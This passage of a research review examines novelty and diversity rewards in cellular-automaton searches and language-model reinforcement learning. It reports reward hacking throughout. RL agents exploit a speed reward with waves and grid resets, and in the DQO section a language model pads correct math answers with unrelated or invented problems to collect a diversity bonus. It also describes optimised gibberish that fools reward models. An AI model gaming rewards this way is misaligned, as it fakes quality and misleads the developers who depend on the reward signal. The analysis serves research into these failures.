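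The third exploit is to clear the grid. The measured centre of mass then returns to the centre in a single step, and the agent gets a reward for the whole distance. Only HARLI learned to do this, by toggling every cell in its area at once.

Waves and resets work well together because a wave carries the centre of mass outwards and a reset brings it back. The reward adds up the length of every movement, so a round trip is rewarded in both directions even though the net displacement is zero. Davis reports that this combination may earn ten times as much reward as a common glider, or about 3.5 cells per step. An agent would reach that figure if it moved the centre of mass 35 cells out and 35 cells back every 20 steps.

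The combination also works under rules on which the agent did not train. *The Control Problem, etc*, a page about the HARLI agent, reports that the agent evolved under B3/S023, B3/S236, B3/S237 and B3/S238 and also earned high rewards in the Game of Life, B3/S23. The common lightweight and middleweight spaceships don't work under all five rules, but the wave does, because its front depends only on births and the rules differ only in which cells survive. A test on new rules would not have exposed this exploit, since it carries over better than the spaceships that the reward was meant to encourage.

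These results show agents exploiting the speed reward. Davis's main experiment also used the distillation reward, which did not prevent the exploits. The distillation reward may have added to the reward for the chaotic boundary, but the paper doesn't report the two rewards separately. It also doesn't show an agent exploiting the autoencoder reward alone.

Yang (2023), in *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton*, had similar trouble when searching for rules instead of agents. The search covered the 2¹⁴⁰ two-state rules that treat all four orientations of a cell's surroundings alike. Yang writes that scores based directly on patterns in space and time were prone to "cheating", in which a rule earned the maximum score with novel but simple behaviour. The paper doesn't describe these behaviours. Yang then switched to novelty search, describing each rule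 by several measurements of a grid's complexity. This flagged a rule for visual inspection. Under that rule, small clusters of cells join into larger formations that copy themselves every 1,556 steps. Yang saw such formations in no other rule among the few hundred thousand examined, and calls the method "somewhat successful".

### Optimising reconstruction error directly

*An Open-Ended Challenge in Simple Complexity, Exploration, and Machine Creativity*, an early project page for the contest, compares the rewards for fixed behaviours, such as setting up an oscillator once or toggling 2% of the action area at random. The autoencoder and distillation rewards both fell within a few hundred steps on repetitive patterns and were higher on complex, chaotic ones. In another demonstration, the distillation reward declined while a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, ran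 normally. It rose again after the gliders had gone around the grid and crashed into the gun. An agent trained on either reward would thus have a reason to create disorder, though nothing was optimising the rewards in these demonstrations, so they don't show that an agent would learn to do this.

Many evolutionary searches with an autoencoder reward the distance between a candidate's code and the codes of earlier candidates, not the autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) does this for drawings of spaceships, and *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022) does it for buildings. The Minecraft study also reports reconstruction error, but as a check on the autoencoder, where a low error is good. With a distance-based score, two frames of noise earn novelty only if the encoder gives them different codes.

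*Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* (2019) trains one autoencoder on the behaviour of each earlier policy and rewards a new policy for states that these autoencoders reproduce badly. An exponential function limits the reward, which prevents noise from producing an unbounded reward, but noise could still produce one close to the maximum.

In *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space*, Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues (2019) compared the two uses of an autoencoder. Their algorithm, TAXONS, evolves controllers for simulated robots. A camera takes a picture at the end of each run, and an autoencoder compresses it to a code of ten numbers. In each round, the program selects controllers either by distance between codes or by reconstruction error, choosing between the two at random with equal probability. Paolo and colleagues also tested versions that use only one of these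 criteria.

They divided the possible final positions of the robot, or of a cube that it pushes, into 2,500 squares and measured success as the share of squares that the saved controllers reached. The comparison below also includes novelty search with access to the true positions. They ran each method 20 times per task.

| Task | True positions | TAXONS (both scores) | Error alone, compared with TAXONS | Code distance alone, compared with TAXONS |
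| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot in a maze | 73.0% | 66.0% | worse | similar |
| Four-legged robot | 55.9% | 41.6% | better | worse |
| Arm pushing a cube | 63.9% | 39.2% | worse | similar |

Selection by reconstruction error alone did better than random selection in all three tasks and did not collapse into trivial output. For the four-legged robot, it also did better than the combined method. Paolo and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder first learned to reproduce the robot's body, so the codes reflected the robot's position. Later it learned the legs, and selection by code distance began to collect robots with trivial differences in leg arrangement instead of robots in different places. The error depended more on the large body than on the thin legs, so selection by error kept favouring new positions.

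This is weak evidence that reconstruction error would be safe in a cellular automaton. The simulated scene is plain, and a controller can change little in the final picture except the position of the robot or cube and the arrangement of the robot's limbs, so it can't fill the picture with noise. Even so, Paolo and colleagues call sensitivity to distractors a major limitation and cite the legs as an example. An agent in Carle's Game has far more control over the autoencoder's input, and under a chaotic rule such as Seeds it can cover the whole grid with disorder by toggling a few cells.

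## Scoring simulated worlds with a pretrained vision model

A novelty score that compares pixels treats every frame of fresh noise as new, although to a person they all look like static. An alternative is to compare embeddings, the vectors that a trained network assigns to images. Images with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Training on photographs requires a network to distinguish cats from cars, but not one frame of static from another, so the network may give all static nearly the same vector, in which case noise would score almost no novelty.

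Photographs contain little pure static, so the network never learned to group frames of static together, and nothing guarantees that it will. Researchers have to measure where the vectors for these frames fall.

### Autoencoders trained on the substrate's own images

Before researchers used pretrained models to score simulated worlds, they trained networks on images from the simulation itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019) searched Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. Some Lenia patterns hold together and resemble microscopic animals, and the paper calls these "animals". In each round, the search program picks a random target in a space of image features and finds the earlier run whose final image came closest to it. It then randomly changes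 that run's settings and runs Lenia again for 200 steps. Which patterns count as different therefore depends on the features.

They compared four sets of features with a purely random search, in ten repetitions of 5,000 runs each:

- five hand-picked features, such as total activity and asymmetry
- the code of an autoencoder trained beforehand on 558 patterns, half of them animals that a person had found
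- the code of an autoencoder that the program kept retraining on the search's own images
- the code of an autoencoder with random weights.

Both trained autoencoders led to a wider variety of animals than the hand-picked features, and to about the same variety of patterns that fill the grid. Random weights did no better than random search.

Reinke and colleagues attribute the result to autoencoders blurring fine detail, so that the code mainly records a pattern's overall form. Animals differ in form, while patterns that fill the grid often differ only in texture. An encoder with this bias should also give two frames of noise similar codes, which a novelty score needs, but it would lose real differences between two structured patterns that fill the grid. The measure of variety may share this bias, because it relied partly on another autoencoder of the same type, trained on 42,500 patterns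 from all the searches.

### ASAL and the nearest earlier frame

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that images from a single substrate are too uniform to teach a network to see as people do. Their method, ASAL, instead uses networks already trained on large image collections. The main one is CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the internet to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Captions rarely describe individual pixels, so this training did little to make CLIP's vectors retain pixel-level detail.

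ASAL can search for a simulation that matches a text prompt, for a set of simulations that look different from one another, or for a single simulation that keeps looking new. For the last of these, let z_T be the CLIP vector of the frame at step T, scaled to length 1. The inner product ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ measures the similarity of two frames and equals 1 if they are identical. ASAL looks for the simulation that minimises

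E_T [ max ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ over all earlier T′ ],

the average similarity between a frame and the most similar frame before it. Subtracting this from 1 gives a novelty score that rises as frames become less familiar. It is a form of novelty search in which a simulation competes with its own past.

Kumar and colleagues mention that this worked better in preliminary experiments than rewarding the variance of the vectors. They don't give a reason, but simple arithmetic suggests one. The table shows both scores for five sequences of 32 frames, assuming that unrelated frames have similarity 0.

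| Sequence | Variance | Mean distance to nearest earlier frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Two unrelated frames in alternation | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Noise, similarity 0.5 between frames | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Noise, similarity 0.95 between frames | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 32 unrelated frames | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A world that alternates between two pictures has about half the variance of one that never repeats. If novelty is instead measured as each frame's distance from the nearest earlier frame, the alternating world gets a nonzero score only once, when the second picture first appears. This matters for Life-like rules because a quarter of them, those with B0 but without S8, make a blank grid alternate between fully on and fully off forever.

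Comparing a frame of noise with earlier frames doesn't lower its score, because it is about equally far from all of them, so only the embedding can. If the cells are compared directly, as lists of zeros and ones, two frames of noise have a similarity of about 0.5, which gives the third row. The fourth row assumes that the network gives them nearly the same embedding.

The score also doesn't measure some of what people value. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would score extremely high, but a lone glider on a 64 by 64 grid with joined edges scores close to zero. The glider returns to its starting place after 256 steps, so sampling it every 64 steps gives four different frames that then repeat.

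### The search of all Life-like rules

Kumar and colleagues computed this score for all 262,144 Life-like rules. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps from 256 random starting grids of 64 by 64 cells and used 32 time steps from each run, for a total of about 2.1 billion frames. The highest-scoring rules they picture produce complex, changing patterns, which they describe as lying on the edge of chaos. The Game of Life scores in the top 5%.

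Checking where the Game of Life ranks is a reasonable first test, because a score that put it near the bottom would be hard to defend. But it is only one rule, and a random ranking would put it in the top 5% one time in twenty. Up to about 13,000 rules could also rank above it, and looking at each for ten seconds would take 36 hours. Kumar and colleagues show only a selection, and they had no human labels like those Cisneros and colleagues used for their complexity score, so nobody knows what share of the top 5% a person would find interesting.

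Many rules might also beat the Game of Life simply because they keep changing. On a grid of this size, the Game of Life often settles into still and blinking patterns, after which every sampled frame repeats an earlier one. A rule that never settles can keep scoring as novel even if it does nothing interesting.

Kumar and colleagues also mapped all the rules by the CLIP vectors of their final frames. The highest-scoring rules lie close together on a small island. The researchers see this as meaningful structure, and it may be. But it also means that these rules' final frames have similar CLIP vectors, so the rules could share a texture for which CLIP's vectors happen to vary a lot.

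They did not run this search in their other substrates. In Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking, preliminary experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain. They left out neural cellular automata, whose update rule is a neural network, because they suspected it was too expressive and might not produce meaningful structure.

That last omission removes the hardest test. Life-like rules have so few settings that a search has little freedom to find pictures that exploit CLIP. A neural cellular automaton has far more parameters. For their text-prompt experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained such automata by gradient descent through CLIP for a million iterations. If the same procedure targeted the novelty score, it could alter a picture in whatever way changes the vector most. The researchers note that, at the extreme, a substrate could set every pixel of a video, which would be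 useless for studying emergence.

### The comparison with pixels

The evidence that embeddings beat pixels comes mostly from ASAL's search for diverse sets. In Lenia and Boids, the program kept a population of 8,192 simulations. In each of 100,000 rounds, it added 32 mutants and then removed the 32 least novel members. Kumar and colleagues ran this search with CLIP, with DINOv2 (a vision model trained without text) and with raw pixels. They compared the results by eye rather than by measurement, and judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing diversity that people would recognise, and both better than pixels.

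A plot for the search over time shows the paths of three rules in CLIP space. The rule found with pixel distance converges, while the one found with CLIP distance spreads out more than the Game of Life. A noisy rule would converge like this if CLIP gave all its frames similar vectors. The rule found with CLIP distance has an advantage in this comparison because it was selected in the same space that the plot uses.

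### The missing score for noise

Kumar and colleagues report no score for pure noise in the paper or its appendix. Their exhaustive search included chaotic rules such as Seeds, and the top-ranked patterns shown in the paper are indirect evidence that chaos scores lower. A direct test would take little compute, since it only requires applying the same formula to frames in which each cell is set at random.

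*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) uses the score to evaluate Lenia simulations, and its averages for different starting prompts range from 0.037 to 0.058. If two frames of noise had a similarity of 0.94 in CLIP space, noise would score 0.06, higher than all of these averages. So for noise to score lower than the simulations, CLIP would have to find noise frames more alike than successive stages of a Lenia simulation.

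Baid and colleagues steered their search with a second model, Gemma-3, rather than with the score. Gemma-3 proposed a new text target based on a video of the current simulation, and ASAL then searched for a simulation that matched it. After eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts, the novelty score had risen by an average of 0.009, with a standard error of 0.004. That falls just short of the usual 5% significance level in a t-test on the nine differences. In a version that kept all earlier targets in force, the score rose by 0.002, with the same standard error. Some simulations in that version went blank and stayed blank, and in one run Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" four times in a row.

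*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) uses the same CLIP encoder and compares optimised simulations with random settings of the same substrate. Random settings are a useful baseline, but they don't necessarily produce noise.

### Stability and spread in Lenia

Other recent searches in Lenia add conditions to novelty to avoid trivial output. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, ranked patterns by their distance from the average pattern, by how sparsely occupied their region of an autoencoder's code space was, and by stability. The stability score is −(1/n) Σ |zᵢ − z̄|, where z₁ to zₙ are a pattern's codes over n time steps and z̄ is their mean. They argue that a search for novelty alone would produce patterns that explode or vanish, but they didn't run that search. In 50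 trials of each method, the combined ranking produced 0.91% higher diversity and 1.06% lower compressed length than stability alone. Both differences are statistically significant but very small.

A frozen pattern gets the maximum stability score of zero. Noise would get the same score if the encoder gave all its frames the same code, though the same encoding would keep noise from earning novelty over time. The other two objectives limit this problem, since a second noisy pattern would land in a part of the code space that the first already occupies.

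In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of goal-setting program as Reinke and colleagues, rather than maximising a score. They searched Flow-Lenia, a variant of Lenia in which total matter stays constant. The program's targets are random combinations of values for seven measurements, which are evolutionary activity, the size of an MP4 video of the run, and the entropy of the final distribution of matter at five resolutions. With each measurement divided into five ranges, the search reached 576 combinations of ranges, compared with 205 for random settings.

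Video size is a form of compressed length, and Michel and colleagues observed that chaotic stages of a run compress poorly. But a search that spreads its targets over the whole range devotes only part of its effort to chaos. Looking through the results, they found that the most interesting runs were balanced across several measurements and had the maximum on none. This observation is informal, and it leaves a person to find the interesting runs in the archive, a task for which they built a browsing tool.

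### Models as judges of interest

A model can also judge interest directly instead of supplying distances. In *OMNI*, Zhang and colleagues argue from Goodhart's law that any hand-written measure of interest will fail once a search optimises it. They instead use a language model, which has learned what people find interesting from the text people write. Given the tasks that an agent already does well, the model predicts which of the remaining tasks would be worth learning, so nobody has to write a rule to exclude tasks such as collecting one more piece of wood.

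Goodhart's law also applies to the model's judgments, since they too are a measure that differs from what people want. The argument for using the model can only be that its errors are smaller or harder to exploit than those of other measures. In the experiment with 1,128 fixed tasks, the agent had little opportunity to exploit the model's errors because it could not write new task descriptions that the model would rate more favorably.

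Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) tested models as judges but gave them much more freedom. They recreated Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, where users evolved pictures by choosing their favourites from a page of mutated versions. Users published the results and built on one another's work. Each picture comes from a small neural network that computes a colour for every point. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 2,000 sessions of 20 generations each.

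In some runs, each of the model's choices had a set probability of being replaced by a random action. The resulting archives were measured in three ways. Visual coverage is the radius that 100 spheres need to contain the embeddings of all the images. Semantic coverage is the same radius for embeddings of one-sentence captions that Gemini wrote. Semantic recall measures how closely each of 1,824 nouns matches its best image in the archive.

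| Archive | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, no random choices | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| 25% random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| 75% random | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.084 |
| All selections random | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.082 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
| Everything random, including branching and publication | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
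| Human users | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |

The model's unaided archive scores almost the same as an entirely random one on both coverage measures. The model got stuck on a few forms and published dozens of near-copies, while the random process produced varied but mostly meaningless images. Adding some randomness to the model's choices broke the repetition. With more randomness, visual coverage stayed high but the images became less recognisable, as the fall in recall shows. A designer who tuned randomness for visual coverage alone would choose 75%.

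Even when every selection was random, the model still chose which published image to start from and how to rate it, and it kept returning to the same ones. A measure of how evenly the family tree branches gave 0.275 for these runs, compared with 0.363 for people and 0.540 for random choice. The model could also start from a fresh population, but it did so less often than people did. Earle and colleagues write that even among highly noisy images the model "always has a clear favorite". A search that uses only the rankings of such a model can't detect when none of the images is worth keeping.

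Semantic coverage was highest when the model adopted one of 1,000 personalities in each session. The score of 0.734 (standard error 0.013) is level with that of the human archive. But 200 to 400 of the images (10–20%) were uninterpretable, high-frequency patterns that were almost absent from the other runs. If Gemini captions each of these patterns differently, the patterns land far apart in the caption space and raise the coverage. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a network's errors, and suggest captioning each image several times to see whether the description stays the same.

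Some of these patterns may simply be what the agents were asked to produce. Among 40 published examples of the personalities, three call for images like tape tracking errors, video feedback or bad television reception. An agent with one of these instructions would be following it by producing static, but scoring that static as a wealth of meanings would still be an error in the metric.

The results also depend on which model is the judge. With two versions of Qwen3-VL, the images collapsed completely into high-frequency noise, even though the models were told to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often settled on mushroom shapes, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge.

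### Shared vision and shared blind spots

Pretrained models help because they encode knowledge about images that no simple formula contains. The same CLIP score works on any substrate that can be rendered as an image, without new features for each one. It also handles frozen output well. In a Lenia example, Kumar and colleagues found that the CLIP vector stopped changing just when the simulation appeared to have settled.

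The objection is that a search inherits the model's errors along with its knowledge. Earle and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on images that people cannot recognise but that classifiers label with high confidence. A novelty search rewards images that the model places far apart, even if the model doesn't label them confidently. If the model classified every patch of static as a different object, the search would never run out of such images.

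Models can also miss differences that people notice. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered so heavily that CLIP recognises only 24% of them on one dataset and 33% on another, where guessing would get 10%. The classifier they were made for still gets 100% right. A novelty score based on that classifier could treat the original and the altered image as the same.

Even without errors of this kind, an image can be far from others in the embedding without being interesting. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) measures how improbable an image's CLIP vector is and cautions that an unusual image is not necessarily valuable in its aesthetics or meaning.

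A second model can catch some of these errors, as CLIP does with the altered images. But CLIP can make errors of its own when images contain printed words. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a score based on how images cluster in CLIP space lost its predictive value when the images contained a small variety of printed text, while the same score computed with DINOv2 remained predictive. Kumar and colleagues, however, suggest that large vision models may be converging on similar representations of the world. As models become more alike, a second one becomes less useful as a check on the first.

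## Diversity bonuses in language-model training

Researchers also use embeddings and model judges in language-model training, to keep a model's answers from becoming too alike. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This improves the typical answer but makes the answers less varied. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies that found this loss of variety in wording, sentence structure, meaning and concepts.

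When a model loses diversity in story writing or travel advice, everyone gets much the same answer. In mathematics, a model that always tries the same method will keep failing on any problem where that method doesn't work. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), pass@1 often improves during training while pass@k for large k gets worse.

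### Why training narrows the answers

The usual training objective doesn't favour one correct answer over another. It is the average reward minus β times a penalty (the KL divergence) for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and R(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if not. All correct answers are thus multiplied by the same factor. If the starting model used one correct method 14 times as often as another, so would the ideal trained model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this point, and adds that researchers observe narrowing all the same.

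Real training takes small steps and doesn't reach the ideal. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 70% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 25%. In a simplified setting where each option has its own adjustable score, a training step changes that score in proportion to p·(R − R̄), where p is the option's probability, R is its reward, and R̄ is the average reward, here 0.75. A's score rises by 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175 units and B's by only 0.0125. The gap between them widens at every step, although both methods are correct. The penalty works against this, but it is often weak, and some researchers leave it out.

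Much of this training also uses problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight is right, the chance that 256 attempts at that rate all fail is less than one in a hundred trillion. More training on the problem therefore can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the favoured solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above that of the base model.

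A narrow range of answers can also slow training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason some systems reward a task-setter for tasks with uncertain outcomes. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that this stage of training relies on variety among the sampled answers.

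A diversity bonus is an extra reward for answers that differ from the others. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists bonuses based on an answer's likelihood, distances between embeddings, and the overlap of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). All of these are proxies, because two solutions can use the same method in different words or different methods in similar words.

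### The determinant as a measure of diversity

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use embeddings. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), works as follows:

1. The model writes k answers to the same prompt, usually four.
2. A small pretrained network turns each answer into a vector of length 1.
3. The program fills a k by k matrix L with the inner products of these vectors. Each entry is the similarity of two answers, so the diagonal entries are all 1.
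4. The determinant of L is the diversity of the group.

For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1·1 − s·s = 1 − s². It is 0 for identical answers, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, 0.75 at 0.5, and 1 for unrelated answers. It equals the squared area of the parallelogram that the two answers' vectors span. With more answers it becomes a squared volume, which is zero whenever one vector is a linear combination of the others.

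A simpler measure would be the average distance between pairs of answers. The table compares the two measures for groups of four answers, with 1 − s as the distance. The last column gives the version DQO uses in training, log det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix. Without I, two identical answers would make the logarithm minus infinity.

| Four answers | Average pairwise distance | det L | log det(L + I) |
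| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four copies | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two copies each of two unrelated answers | 0.67 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Four different answers, similarity 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.47 |
| Four unrelated answers | 1.00 | 1 | 2.77 |

Average distance ranks two pairs of copies above four different answers that have something in common. A model can therefore earn a high score by alternating between two answers that are far apart. The determinant ranks the four different answers higher, with or without I.

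Chen and colleagues tried both measures on a prompt that asks for a city to visit and a reason, and sampled each trained model 100 times. Without a diversity bonus, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average distance as the bonus, it named four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers. Both are in the southern United States, so the embedding probably didn't separate them by location. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, seven of them only once. The improvement is smaller than the count of cities suggests, because 45 of the recommendations were for Budapest. The chance that two random recommendations match is about 94% without a bonus, 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant. Chen and colleagues used only one prompt for this test and reported no repeated training runs.

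### A right answer followed by unrelated text

The method failed on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. At first, Chen and colleagues based the quality reward only on the final answer, as is common when training on math problems. The model learned to solve the problem, put the answer where the checker would find it, and then write about something else.

In their example, the question is how many coins Gretchen has if 70 are gold and she has 30 more gold coins than silver ones. The model correctly answers 110, then writes out a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and starts to solve that too.

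A model can receive both the correctness reward and a larger diversity bonus by adding unrelated text to a correct solution, because the bonus depends on the whole text while the checker looks only at the final answer. DQO gives each answer a bonus equal to the amount by which the group's diversity score would fall without it. If four correct solutions have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, each receives a bonus of about 0.27. Adding unrelated endings that reduce the similarity to 0.5 raises each bonus to about 0.56, and the answers are still correct. Giving a wrong answer in order to be different would usually lower the total reward. With four answers and the usual weight of 1, the bonus for a completely unrelated answer is only 0.47 higher than the bonus for a copy, which is less than the 1 that a correct answer typically receives.

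Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that unrelated text would reduce the bonus. The model adapted by adding related text. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days, it correctly answered 5, then made up and solved a problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. The added problem doesn't help answer the question, but it shares a name, a style and a kind of arithmetic with it, which presumably keeps the similarity high.

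Measuring diversity only on the text up to the end of the answer would prevent both examples. But a model could still put the irrelevant text before the answer, where a checker of final answers would also ignore it.

Chen and colleagues no longer saw the behaviour after they replaced the answer checker with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, a reward model trained on human preferences to score a response as a whole. The trained model solved 76.3% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt and 91.2% within ten, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for the same training without the diversity term. A simpler bonus for randomness in the choice of tokens did slightly better, with 77.0% and 92.6%.

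The DQO paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and one discrepancy suggests caution about small differences. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the average reward for DQO's standard setting is 5.92 in one table and 6.56 in another, although all the diversity figures agree. Ordinary training scored 5.65, so the gap of 0.64 between the tables is more than twice the 0.27 improvement implied by the lower figure.

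A strong diversity bonus can also lower quality even when training includes a reward model. When Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of I from 1 to 0.1, which penalizes near-copies much more heavily, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the Dolly answers rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Gibberish that reward models like

The repair relies on the reward model to give low scores to irrelevant text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two larger reward models from the same Skywork family. Random gibberish scored badly, but gibberish optimised for a high score outscored good reference answers more than nine times out of ten.

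So the reward model can probably detect random text, like the endings that the bonus first produced. It gives less protection against text that training has selected for its high reward-model score. Ordinary training is much less likely to find such text than a deliberate attack is, because it starts from a model that writes normal language, and the penalty for moving away from that model lowers the reward for strange text. Chen and colleagues saw no gibberish, but they trained for only three passes over the data, so their result doesn't show what longer or stronger optimisation would produce.

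Milder versions occur without an attack. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on a self-verification signal inserted non-English tokens into their stories. In one example, a run of stray symbols interrupts an otherwise normal sentence about a journalist. This can happen without a diversity bonus, but a bonus would add to the incentive if the embedding treated different stray symbols as different content.

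Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because many reasoning tasks have an exact checker but no good model of overall quality. Using a reward model instead of the checker replaces a reliable test of correctness with a less reliable test of relevance.

### Paying only for correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact checker and limits the bonus instead. Its method, DIVER, measures diversity in two ways within a group of eight answers. Textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU between an answer and each of the others, where BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share. Equational diversity is the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers.

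The reward is

r′ = r + λ · clip(d, 0, σ) · 1[correct],

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the diversity, and the last factor is 1 only if the answer is correct. The clip caps the bonus at σ, so extreme diversity earns no more than moderate diversity. Hu and colleagues also reduce λ during training, so that the model explores early and concentrates on correctness later. Restricting the bonus to correct answers resembles a minimal criterion in evolution.

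They tested the restriction by changing which answers could earn the bonus. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn it, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. Longer text has more room to differ, and on a hard problem a model can produce a different answer much more easily than a correct one. Adding a length penalty controlled the length, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the version that restricted the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems.

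Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Such proofs normally require the added rewards to have the same total whatever the agent does. Here they add up to the diversity of the finished answer, which depends on what the model writes. Two correct answers with diversities of 0.2 and 0.6 earn the same reward without the bonus but different rewards with it, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The experiment with wrong answers is better evidence of what the bonus can do.

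The restriction to correct answers wouldn't by itself have stopped the exploit on GSM8K, because the answers that used it were correct. A model can raise equational diversity in the same way. A solution with four formulas that also appear in other answers scores 0, but if the model appends four irrelevant formulas that appear in no other answer, the score rises to 4/8 = 0.5. The cap and the falling λ reduce the reward for doing this but don't remove the incentive.

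Some evidence suggests that DIVER's models don't pad their answers. Hu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rank the responses by completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER first in 76.4% of cases. Padding should hurt both relevance and efficiency, though this evidence too depends on a model's judgment.

The gains in accuracy are modest. The table gives average scores for versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

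| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the base model | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| GRPO with a looser limit on updates | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Control of token-level randomness | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| DIVER, textual diversity | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, equational diversity | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

DIVER also did better than the alternatives when models had several attempts at each problem. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, its pass@32 was 50.0%, 6.7 points higher than the method that controls token-level randomness. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of two problems. The main results don't include the spread between training runs, so it isn't clear how much of the smaller differences is due to chance. The advantage recurred in several other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where the gain over GRPO was 1.5 points in mathematics.

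When no program can check whether responses are correct, a quality threshold can replace that check. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that rewarding diversity alone can favour irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long responses. Its method rewards diversity only above a quality threshold that depends on the prompt, and penalises excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting. Responses below the threshold are still rewarded for better quality, so the model can learn to reach it. The penalties cover only the kinds of trivial variation that the designers thought of.

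*GARDO* (2025) uses a related rule for models that generate images. If an image's advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group, is positive, the rule multiplies it by the image's distance from the most similar other image. A below-average image therefore gains nothing by being unusual, and a good image that nearly copies another gains very little. Because diversity is a multiplier, designers don't have to balance two rewards on different scales.

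### Surprise measured against a frozen model

If a whole group of answers drifts towards one style, comparing each answer with the rest of the group doesn't reveal it. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how unlikely each answer would have been before reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the starting model gives each token in the answer a probability p, and the token's surprise is −log p. An answer's novelty is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens.

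The program then compares the correct answers to the same prompt. It calculates how many standard deviations each answer's novelty is above or below their mean, clips this to between −2 and 2, and adds 0.1 times the result to the reward. A correct answer can gain up to 0.2 for being novel or lose up to 0.2 for being predictable, and wrong answers get no adjustment.

The score uses only the 100 most surprising tokens because the answers run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. Average surprise over the whole text hardly differs between answers to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.024, compared with 0.276 for the top 100 tokens. A frozen copy of the model computes the score because a score based on the current model would drift during training.

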